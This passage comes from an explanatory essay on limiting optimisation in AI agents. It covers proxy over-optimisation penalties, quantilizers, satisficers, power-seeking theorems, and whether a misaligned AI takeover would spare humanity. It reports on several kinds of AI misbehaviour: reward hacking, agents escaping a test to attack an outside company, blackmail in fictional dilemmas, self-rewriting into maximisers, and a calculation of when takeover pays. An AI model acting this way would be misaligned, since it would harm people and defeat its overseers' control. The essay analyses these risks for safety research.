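An agent can safely optimise the better proxy several times harder, but even a correlation of 0.99 can't guarantee any gain when the agent picks from the top 0.1% of actions ranked by the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the actions they would take in the same state. In a version of the insulin simulation where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time than the base policy would. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee that true reward improves.

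They tested the penalties on simulations including several from Pan and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) at whichever penalty strength worked best.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
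| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the agents did much worse than the policies they started from, while with the χ² penalty they did better on every task. The proxies were the same in both cases, so the penalty alone made the difference. But better rewards could still improve the results further. In the pandemic simulation, an agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65, far above any agent trained on the proxy. Developers usually can't find the best penalty strength by measuring the true reward, since they can't observe it.

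### Evidence from language models

For the chatbot, the two kinds of penalty did almost equally well, with a gap of 0.13 that is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. A chatbot that gives a single answer doesn't move through a series of states, so comparing states adds nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues expect comparing states to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model as the true reward. They didn't train on it directly because they found that it too could be exploited.

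A KL penalty can also be too restrictive. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that the penalty keeps a language model close to its starting point regardless of where the reward model is reliable. An unusual answer may be safe to reward if the reward model was trained on many similar ones.

The *Quantilization* page on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety and rationality, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-n sampling comes close to it. Choosing the best of n answers makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the expected harm is at most n times that of a single random answer. The experiments by Gao and colleagues, which used up to 60,000 answers, therefore approximately test a quantilizer at up to 16 bits of optimisation. Their formula, in which the gold reward rises and then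 falls, suggests that such an agent can still over-optimise if its designers choose too small a q.

A small calculation by Wahi, with five possible outputs, allows an exact comparison of the methods. The output that the proxy scores highest is also the rarest, with a base probability of 0.5% and a true reward of only 0.1. Average true reward starts at 0.31. As optimisation gets stronger, it peaks at about 0.67 with a KL penalty and about 0.68 with selection, then falls. On the same numbers, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would reach 0.79.

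Wahi's second proxy is wrong in a different way, giving its highest score to a worthless output that already occurs half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would choose this output every time and get a true reward of zero. Quantilizing protects people from errors about rare actions, but not common ones.

### An unsafe base distribution

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. One obvious choice is a language model that imitates people. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn imagines asking such a model to describe how a good person would carry out a task, sampling many answers and returning the best. The model might sometimes imitate a person who only believes they are good. As the number of samples grows, it might imitate ever more capable people, and eventually a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. If one answer in a million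 comes from such an AI and always ranks highest, the chance of returning its answer is at most 0.1% with a thousand samples but 63% with a million.

A model that predicted people perfectly could have the opposite fault. If a particular person's actions were almost fully predictable, the top 1% of the model's predictions would be nearly the same as the rest, and quantilizing would achieve very little.

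Some tasks may have no safe and effective value of q. Thomas Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* (2024) considers a goal, such as curing cancer, that most successful plans achieve by unsafe means. Suppose one plan in a million succeeds, and nine in ten of those are unsafe. A quantilizer strong enough to succeed every time would choose an unsafe plan 90% of the time. MIRI hoped the base distribution would make unsafe plans too bizarre to choose. But if cures are also very rare under that distribution, an agent that reliably finds one must already be selecting among bizarre plans.

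Another idea is to discard the very best plans as well as the mediocre ones. In the step-counting example, removing the top 0.1% would eliminate the fracture year and leave only long walks at q = 0.149. A reply to the 2023 forum question *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* accepts this for simple tasks such as stacking blocks, where a plan at the 99th percentile is good enough and all the disasters rank higher. The upper cutoff would not help with the cancer cure, because the plans that succeed and the plans that kill people rank in the same range.

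### Many small steps

Most agents make a long series of decisions, and the factors of 1/q from each decision can multiply. An agent that quantilizes each of ten decisions at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. To keep the total factor to 10 over a hundred decisions, the agent could make each action only about 2% more likely, which is hardly any optimisation. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games.

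The agent could instead quantilize over complete plans, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once. But it usually can't choose a complete plan in advance, because it has to respond to events. Gillen suggests building the plan one action at a time, choosing each action based on the earlier ones so that complete plans still have the right probabilities. A commenter doubted that many real sets of plans can be divided up so neatly.

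A quantilizer could also undo its own restraint in a single step by handing the task to a maximiser. MIRI argues that this would be a bizarre thing to do under a base distribution of human actions. That argument is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because people now routinely hand their work to powerful AI agents. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximiser, and his best guess at a remedy is to penalise plans that greatly increase the agent's power.

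### Pressure to optimise harder

A company can nearly always get better results by making q a little smaller. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% raises the average from 2.7 to 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. The permitted harm also grows tenfold. The company would notice the improvement immediately but might not notice the harm until something went badly wrong. One of Gillen's commenters raised this problem, and Gillen agreed that developers would need to coordinate. He hoped they would be slightly less tempted to change a value of q based on measurement than one picked by hand.

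The simplest quantilizer needs about 1/q samples, so 10 bits of optimisation take about a thousand samples and 20 bits take about a million. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to spend their money on a larger model than on more samples. Much of the new ability would then be in the base distribution, where q doesn't limit it. A guarantee of at most ten times the base harm is much less reassuring when the base system could do a great deal of harm by itself.

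Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't make a useless goal useful. Suppose a quantilizer's only goal is to make paperclips, and it chooses from the best tenth of what a human factory manager might do. Its expected harm will be at most ten times the manager's. But like the weak paperclip maximiser with its one small factory, it won't bring people much closer to the best achievable world, because only an agent with better goals could do that.

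### Do an agent's values have to withstand its own search?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks that agents with good values don't need a perfect measure of how good each plan is. The arguments for quantilizers usually assume that an agent scores every plan and looks for the highest score, which favours plans that the scoring overrates. According to Turner, people don't work like this. Someone who likes candy has thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for it when hungry, and would still like candy if a few of these disappeared. The person has no candy score in their head for a search to exploit. The tendencies guide the search by influencing which plans the person thinks about.

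Turner imagines two children, one who cares only about doing things their mother would judge to be hard work, and one who cares about working hard. The first child has a reason to look for plans that fool the mother, so her judgement must be reliable about every plan the child could think of. The second has no reason to fool anybody and, if able to think ahead, will avoid plans that would lead them to stop working. Similarly, a clever agent that wants diamonds would avoid any plan that merely tricked it into believing it had made some.

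This is a serious objection to treating every capable agent as a maximiser of some fixed score. Gillen had argued that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimising against an internal evaluator. After Turner explained the distinction, Gillen withdrew a paragraph from his proposal and guessed that Turner's kind of agent would act rather like a mild optimiser. Turner disagreed with that description because he thought an agent could be very good at achieving its goals without searching for the plan with the highest evaluation.

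Turner's argument is about errors that an agent would recognise as errors. An agent that values diamonds will try not to fool itself about diamonds, but it has no such reason to correct a difference between its values and ours. One critic replied that this only replaces the worry that the agent would trick its evaluator with the worry that training would give it the wrong values. Turner accepts that a superintelligence that cared about paperclips but not about people would kill everyone, but he expects small differences in values to matter much less. For example, if one student cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, both will probably do well at school. The example is fair, but students choosing how to spend an evening don't do the extreme search that Carlsmith thinks is needed to make similar values diverge.

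## Agents with limited goals: chess engines and satisficers

A chess engine ranks positions on a board and takes nothing else into account, so it has almost none of our values. If we measure preference divergence by how much of what people value an agent leaves out, the engine diverges from us as much as a paperclip maximiser does. It also optimises very hard. If it has 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns and always plays the one it rates highest, its play has a KL divergence of 196 bits from choosing legal moves uniformly at random. The step-counting assistant needed only 10 bits to give its owner stress fractures. Yet engines have played far better than any human for many years without causing people any loss beyond lost chess games.

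The engine is harmless partly because nothing off the board affects its ranking, and partly because it can only submit legal moves. It never distracts its opponent or tampers with the software that records the result. The limit on its actions matters because engines generally play better with more computing time, so extra resources would help this one, but no legal move would get it any. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 also had a narrow goal, to get a high score, but they were able to attack an outside company's systems to achieve it.

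### A world of 100 features

Suppose a world state consists of 100 features, each either on or off, and every combination is equally likely if no agent interferes. People care about only ten of the features, and human utility is the share of those ten that are set the way people prefer.

| What the agent does | Strength in bits | States still possible | Expected human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | about 10^30 | 0.5 |
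| Fixes the 90 features people ignore | 90 | 1,024 | 0.5 |
| Sets the other ten wrongly | 10 | about 10^27 | 0 |
| Sets the other ten correctly | 10 | about 10^27 | 1 |

Bits measure how much an agent narrows the world, but the loss to people depends on which features it fixes. The agent that fixes 90 features rules out all but one state in 10^27, yet people lose nothing compared with the status quo. They are still 0.5 short of the best achievable state, because the agent does nothing for them. The agent that sets the ten wrongly leaves an enormous number of states open, but all of them are worthless to people.

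All this assumes that the agent can fix the 90 features without disturbing the other ten. Suppose people already have all ten as they like them, and fixing each of the 90 has a 1% chance of disturbing one of the ten. The chance that all ten stay as they are is about 40%. If the risk per feature is 0.1%, the chance is 91%.

An agent may also have a reason to disturb things it is indifferent to. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares's model of a world made of bits that are charged, spent or disordered. An agent gains a unit of energy by disordering a charged bit, and can use a unit to recharge a spent one. It wants as many charged bits as possible in the regions it cares about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that it will take energy from a region it is indifferent to whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere. Thorstad finds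 this plausible but unsurprising, and gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning.

Under those rules, if half of the agent's 90 bits are spent and people's ten bits are all charged, the agent will burn all ten to raise its own total from 45 to 55. If all 90 of its bits are charged, burning people's bits would gain it nothing. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases, so people's safety depends on whether it has any use for what they have.

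### One pink car

*Mild optimization*, another of Arbital's articles, explains why a goal isn't safe just because an agent can achieve it completely. Suppose an AI has a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car is worth nothing to it, but it can never be quite certain of success, and it prefers a 99.99% chance to a 99.9% chance. If using a little more energy can always raise that chance slightly, the agent will use all the energy it can reach. Bostrom's agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips had the same problem, because it could always check its count again.

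Suppose the paint job has a 10% chance of failing, and each precaution halves the remaining risk. No number of precautions reduces the risk to zero, so the agent never stops. If each precaution also lowers the agent's utility by a millionth of a unit, the agent stops after 16. Such a small penalty is enough because each precaution brings only half the benefit of the one before.

But a penalty gives the agent something else to optimise. An agent with a penalty for its effects on the world might paint the car and then search for bizarre ways to reduce its impact in the twentieth decimal place. *Mild optimization* therefore recommends giving a small task and an impact penalty to an agent that doesn't optimise hard for either.

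### Agents that settle for enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If it needs only a 95% chance of a pink car, it can buy a tin of paint, paint the car and stop. But a plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes, however extreme it is. The definition doesn't determine which of these plans the agent chooses.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the best available decision, so on average it does at least as well as an agent that sometimes doesn't, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. If the task is complicated and the rewrite is simple, rewriting is the easier plan.

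One commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, so Sally's expectation before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises the expectation to nine, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but she would still have to act like a maximiser.

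The example works because the threshold is hard to reach. If Sally needed only eight paperclips, becoming a maximiser would be one acceptable plan among several, and "want" in Armstrong's title would be too strong. *Mild optimization* makes the more careful claim that a satisficer will accept building another satisficer but may accept building a maximiser just as readily. Even that is a problem in an agent that people use often. If it chooses at random among acceptable plans and one in a thousand involves building a maximiser, the chance that it builds at least one over a thousand tasks is 63%.

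It also matters whether the threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. A satisficer that needs an expected nine paperclips would accept a one in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the average is ten. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would reject this gamble, but it is a maximiser with a capped utility function, like the agent with the pink car. Another commenter suggested adding an upper limit, so that the agent wants an expected total between 8 and 11. It would then have a reason not to become an ordinary paperclip maximiser, which would overshoot. Armstrong replied that this too is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. He had also considered requiring a satisficer to keep its expected utility above the threshold in future, but thought it might respond by blinding itself so that bad news could not lower its expectations.

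### Do most ways of choosing lead to power?

A satisficer might seek power even if it never rewrites itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. We can count how many of the six possible orders favour survival under different ways of choosing.

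| How the agent chooses | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random from outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks at random from all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under each of these rules, more orders favour survival than death, because two of the three outcomes require survival. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if, whenever it chooses one set of outcomes, rearranging the utilities would make it choose from another set. If each arrangement that leads to death has n distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, at least n times as many arrangements favour survival. They prove that this applies to satisficers and quantilizers as well as maximisers. Staying alive and keeping options open are forms of power in their sense, so under these rules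 more arrangements favour seeking power than giving it up. The arrangements that favour seeking power aren't always a majority, since the satisficer in the table is equally likely to live or die under four of the six orders.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN can't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward will make it leave. An algorithm that explores better can learn to leave for any reward that requires it. The flexibility that makes an AI useful for many tasks could therefore also make it tend to seek power, although they describe the step from games to real agents as speculation. They exclude from this concern agents whose interests match ours and agents that can't be retargeted. They are also less worried about agents that can be retargeted only over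 immediate actions, but think such agents would be less useful.

Thorstad objects that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which goals designers will choose. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would rank some other act above helping, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to attack her. Thorstad mainly targets an earlier theorem, but his objection also applies to Turner and Tadepalli's generalisation of it.

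He also imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is switched off with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but never leave. Dreamland has more outcomes than the rest of the world, so by the same counting argument most agents would choose to go there. If we accept this conclusion, we have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we are making a claim about what agents value and can no longer rely on counting states. Defenders of the original argument can't easily dismiss the Dreamland argument because the two are so similar.

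Even a correct theorem about keeping options open would leave a large gap in the argument that AI agents will disempower humanity. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he describes asking GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act. Claude Sonnet 4 could presumably have explained what is wrong with blackmail, yet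 it still sometimes misbehaved in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument that AI agents will seek power. He concludes that power is useful for a very wide range of goals, but we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For instance, a fortune and a high office make different things possible. The prediction that agents will seek power is more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would be well placed to achieve any goal. An ordinary AI office assistant rarely has such an option, so for now we can predict little about it from the theorems.

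### Restricting what an agent cares about

Thorstad lists several ways to make agents less willing to take resources from people, including bounded utility functions, risk aversion and rules against certain acts. The pink car example shows that a bounded utility function isn't enough by itself. Rules against certain acts are more promising, because they can limit an agent's means as well as its ends.

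An agent with a utility function need not have unlimited goals, because the function can depend on the agent's own actions or on a small part of the world. This weakens a common argument for expecting unlimited goals, which is that a useful AI must have consistent preferences, or others could exploit it through a cycle of trades, and that consistent preferences amount to a utility function. For example, suppose an AI trades shares purely for profit. Developers could train a second AI that gets a utility of 1 for copying the first AI's next trade if that trade is legal, and for making no trade if it isn't. The second AI would have consistent preferences and would make as much money as the first, apart from the illegal trades.

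This might require two training runs instead of one, and the unrestricted trader has to be safe enough to train and copy. Someone also has to judge which trades are legal. It is much easier to train an agent on results than on the propriety of its actions, because profits are known every evening and a court case can take years. Companies have good reasons to do some of this extra work, since they don't want an agent to empty their accounts or delete their data. Those reasons become weaker if a company thinks it is in a race, or wants an AI to take on very broad responsibilities.

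### Aiming for a range

Another approach gives the agent a target range instead of a quantity to maximise. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, call this range an aspiration. For example, someone might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent has to bring the expected totals within the range, and has no reason to get an eleventh piece or bargain for a lower price.

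At each step, the agent works out which totals it could still reach after each action. If it has only one quantity to control, it can pick any action and, if necessary, randomise between that action and another to bring the expected total to its target. Suppose the target is 10 pieces of fruit. The agent picks a wholesaler whose smallest crate holds 12, and the only shop nearby has 6. Going to the wholesaler with probability two thirds and to the shop with probability one third gives an expected total of 10. Dima and colleagues prove that their method always meets an achievable aspiration, as long as the agent has a correct model of a finite world in which no state ever recurs.

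The customer in this example never gets ten pieces of fruit. An agent could even satisfy the request with a 1% chance of a thousand pieces, like the satisficer that accepted a tiny chance of 10^101 paperclips. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable, avoiding states from which the agent could throw the world into disorder, and staying close to what a person would do. They advise against strictly minimising any of these measures, because that would bring back the problem they are trying to avoid.

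For the pink car, an aspiration could be a success rate of at least 95%. An agent that had reached 95% would gain nothing from a further precaution. Unlike a bare satisficer, it would also have criteria for avoiding extreme plans that reach 95%. But the range has to be wide, because an agent that had to keep the probability between 95.0% and 95.1% might need a great deal of control over the world.

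### Giving an AI what it wants

Developers may find that an AI already has preferences they didn't intend. If these preferences take few resources to satisfy, the developers could satisfy them. Hunger, for comparison, isn't a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person, and most people would steal only if they had no honest way to eat. Similarly, developers could give an AI that wants a high score from its grader a high score on every task, plus a small bonus for good work, as long as nobody catches it undermining them.

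Suppose the developers promise the AI an outcome it values at 0.99 for cooperating, while a successful takeover would get it a perfect score, worth 1, and a failed one would get it 0. A takeover is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is more than 0.99 times the AI's confidence that the developers will keep their promise. If the AI is 95% confident, the takeover needs about a 94% chance of success. If the promised outcome were worth only 0.5, a 48% chance would be enough.

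Satisfying the AI might also improve its work. An AI that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores has a reason to cheat on research that people can't check. If it already has a high score, it can concentrate on the research. But it may also put in less effort, and training it to try harder could make it more difficult to satisfy.

The greatest danger comes from preferences that the AI conceals. If it mostly wants high scores but also has a slight desire for long-term power, satisfying the first desire gives the second much more influence over what it does. Developers would therefore need to be fairly sure beforehand that it has no desire for power, and they would have to keep their promises reliably enough for the AI to believe them. The arrangement wouldn't last forever, because a vastly superhuman AI might be almost certain that a takeover would succeed.

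### When extra resources are no use

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a result that applies to all these designs. If an agent gains new options without giving anything up, and its old options keep their value, the best outcome it can achieve never gets worse, but it may not improve. An agent has a reason to take what people need only if it would gain more from taking it than it would lose by trying.

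A goal of limited scope helps limit value loss because most of the world then doesn't affect the result. The limit has to cover means as well as ends, since a chess-playing agent with internet access could use other people's computers to calculate its next move. A goal saturates if achieving more beyond some point brings no further benefit. Such a goal helps if the agent also accepts a probability of success below 100%.

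A short time horizon makes slow investments unattractive to an agent. Suppose an agent could spend a year gathering resources, getting no utility during that time, and then get twice its usual utility every day forever. If it values each day 1% less than the day before, this plan is worth 5% of what it would get by carrying on as normal. If it values each day 0.01% less, the plan is worth 193%. A short horizon gives much less protection against quick gains, such as breaking into a test's scoring system within a day.

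These limits work better for a task like painting a car than for one like curing cancer. More laboratories, computing power and years would improve the chance of a cure, and people want the agent to care about that chance. People can still limit the agent's budget and actions, but they can't truthfully tell it that more resources wouldn't help.

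## An agent that cares a little about people

Suppose an agent that could take over the world wants every resource it can reach, mostly for ends people don't value, but its utility function also gives a small weight to human welfare. Its preferences are almost as far from ours as a paperclip maximiser's. But people need only a tiny part of the resources it would control, so even a small weight might save them. That depends on how likely the agent is to have such a weight and whether the weight would be enough.

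### If the weight is zero

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them even though the universe has plenty of other resources. It could burn the biosphere for energy and harvest the sun as well, and Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the sun in solar collectors. People who had just built one superintelligence might also build a rival. Like the paperclip maximiser, the AI would trade with people only while that was its best option. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the rest remain because some people like horses.

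In 2024 Yudkowsky argued against the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and the fact that Arnault would hardly miss $77 doesn't mean he will send it to you.

People couldn't count on buying the sunlight either. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26 and the less productive country five out of 50. But if the more productive country could gain more than that hour by taking the other's land, comparative advantage is no reason for it to trade instead.

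Some readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. Yudkowsky's point was that Arnault gives to causes he cares about. He could easily spend $77, so whether he does depends far more on what he wants than on how rich he is. The argument therefore shows that an indifferent AI won't spare people just because the Solar System is large, but it doesn't show that the AI will be indifferent.

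### The price of sparing people

Christiano replied to Soares that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Most of that gain comes from avoiding delay. Industry growing at full speed would wreck the climate, and Christiano guessed that keeping Earth habitable would slow the AI by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, a few distant galaxies would move out of reach during that month. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the extra resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

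Christiano still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he thought indifference was a less likely cause than several others. AIs at war with one another might seize resources from people because a few days' lead could decide the war. A weak AI might be unable to secure victory without killing people, whereas a very powerful one could guard against them using much less than a trillionth of its resources. On this account, a stronger agent with the same small weight on human welfare may be less dangerous, because it can act on that weight without risking its victory.

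In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25%. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. It might not be enough because the AIs are too impatient to accept a month's delay, or because they are in an industrial race. They might also fail to act on it, as people and organisations often do with very minor priorities.

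Keeping people alive might not mean preserving Earth. Greenblatt thinks that leaving the planet intact would probably take less than a billionth of all resources, and that housing people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take even less. Keeping only digital copies of their minds might take about a trillionth. He counts copying as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.

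### Is a little kindness likely?

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about people, and to go on caring as it becomes more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". Christiano finds this far too confident. Humans are the only intelligent species we have observed, and he thinks they would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures. If an AI's preferences are a messy collection of many parts, only a very small part has to be kind. AIs also learn from human writing, and their training usually rewards them for treating people well.

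The usual reply is that human kindness has peculiar causes, such as ancestors who lived among relatives and traded favours. Christiano answers that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds could lack some of them and still have others. He thinks a more persuasive counterargument is that evolution shaped human values while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, which could remove its kindness. He thinks this would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage during training.

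Greenblatt's 85% also includes motives from outside the AI. For example, aliens who cared about people might pay to keep them alive, and an AI might preserve people in the hope of selling them. One reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. If Greenblatt's other figure stayed the same, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough would fall from about 70% to about 10%. These estimates are hard to choose between because we have evidence from only one intelligent species. Soares himself wasn't sure he would put the chance of people ending up dead above 90%.

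### What a small share is worth

Suppose people receive a share s of all the resources within reach, and the best they could do with all of them has a value of 1. If value is linear in resources, a share s has a value of s. If value saturates, most of it comes from the first small part of the resources, as in the function s/(s + 10⁻⁹).

| Share people receive | Value if linear | Value if saturating |
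|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | One trillionth | 0.1% |
| One billionth | One billionth | 50% |
| One millionth | One millionth | 99.9% |
| One thousandth | 0.1% | 99.9999% |

One millionth of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach is 20,000 galaxies, a great deal by present standards. People could be far better off than they are now on either view, but on the linear view they would have lost nearly all the value of the best achievable future.

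Soares cares mostly about what happens to the universe, so he thinks it matters little whether people end up dead or in an alien zoo. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. If so, saying that everyone will almost certainly die could mislead them about what they care about most. Soares guessed that most people would change their minds on reflection. Christiano considers survival more likely than Soares does, but he also cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, so he doesn't regard survival on a small share of resources as a good outcome.

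An agent that gives people a small weight in its preferences may not give them even a small share of its resources. One critic of Greenblatt pointed out that a billionth of the reachable galaxies is still a huge amount in absolute terms. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a tiny fraction of one's resources, however large the total. Many people care in this way, but an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter might not.

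We can see the difference by giving the agent a weight w on human utility H and a weight 1 − w on the resources it keeps for itself. It chooses s to maximise

(1 − w)(1 − s) + w × H(s).

If human utility is linear, the agent gives people nothing whenever w is below one half. If human utility is the saturating function above, the agent gives people more until the loss to the alien goal from giving any more would outweigh the gain to people. People then get a share of √(10⁻⁹ × w/(1 − w)) − 10⁻⁹, or nothing if that is negative.

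| Weight on people | Share they receive | Human utility |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth or less | 0 | 0 |
| One hundred-millionth | 2 billionths | 68% |
| One millionth | 31 billionths | 97% |
| One thousandth | 1 millionth | 99.9% |

A saturating utility function therefore makes the agent more willing to give people something, and makes whatever they receive do more for them. But below a threshold, they still get nothing.

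### How narrow is the target?

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that value is probably not so easy to secure. Their essay is about what humanity does with the future if it survives, but the same reasoning applies to whatever an AI leaves us. They set the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best future we could realistically hope for at 1. One future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the first and extinction is as good as the second for certain.

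Moorhouse and MacAskill ask the reader to imagine a hundred billion free and very happy people living in the Solar System, with no war and hardly any suffering. Most of us would choose a guarantee of this future over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, which implies that it is worth more than 0.1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1. On a linear view it is worth almost nothing, since even an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think our intuition is probably wrong.

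A small share is enough only if the ceiling on value applies to humanity's own contribution and is low enough for us to get near it. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any distant civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total, and over such a small range value is still roughly linear in what we do. In the saturating function above, one star out of the 10²² within reach would be worth almost nothing. To make it worth about 90% of the maximum, we would have to replace 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻²³.

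Even a low ceiling may not be enough if good and bad things count separately. Suppose one star system full of good lives gets halfway to the upper limit, and one full of terrible lives gets halfway to an equally distant lower limit. A civilisation that fills every star but makes one part in 10²² terrible can then reach only about half of the possible value. If people also care about suffering that an AI causes elsewhere, a safe and happy Earth could leave them far short of a good outcome. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling would make a good future much easier to achieve. But then adding one happy star system to a universe of evenly balanced joy and misery could take it from no better than extinction to close to ideal.

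Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five factors each vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.59. One critic noted that such a product can never be negative, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction.

Shulman raised a different objection in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a summary of the essay. He argued that if value depends on many factors, correcting one might raise the future from a ten-billionth of its potential to a billionth, which is still a failure, so there is more to gain by protecting futures in which people would otherwise get nearly everything right. MacAskill replied that this is true for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. Another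 commenter proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that rises ever more slowly. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump from extinction to an ideal future, but thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very attractive.

A narrow target can still be likely to be hit if someone aims at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aeroplanes. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but flight is common because engineers aim for it. This is somewhat reassuring if people control the future and keep trying to improve it, but less so if an AI controls nearly everything and aims mostly at something else.

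Someone unsure whether to accept the linear or the saturating view might average them. With equal confidence in each, a millionth of all resources would be worth about half as much as all of them, assuming that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that assumption is a mistake, because discovering that the universe was a billion times larger would then make the linear view count for a billionth as much in choices between outcomes of a known size. The methods of comparing the views that they find more plausible give the linear view more influence, which makes the small share look worse.

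### Different mixtures of human values

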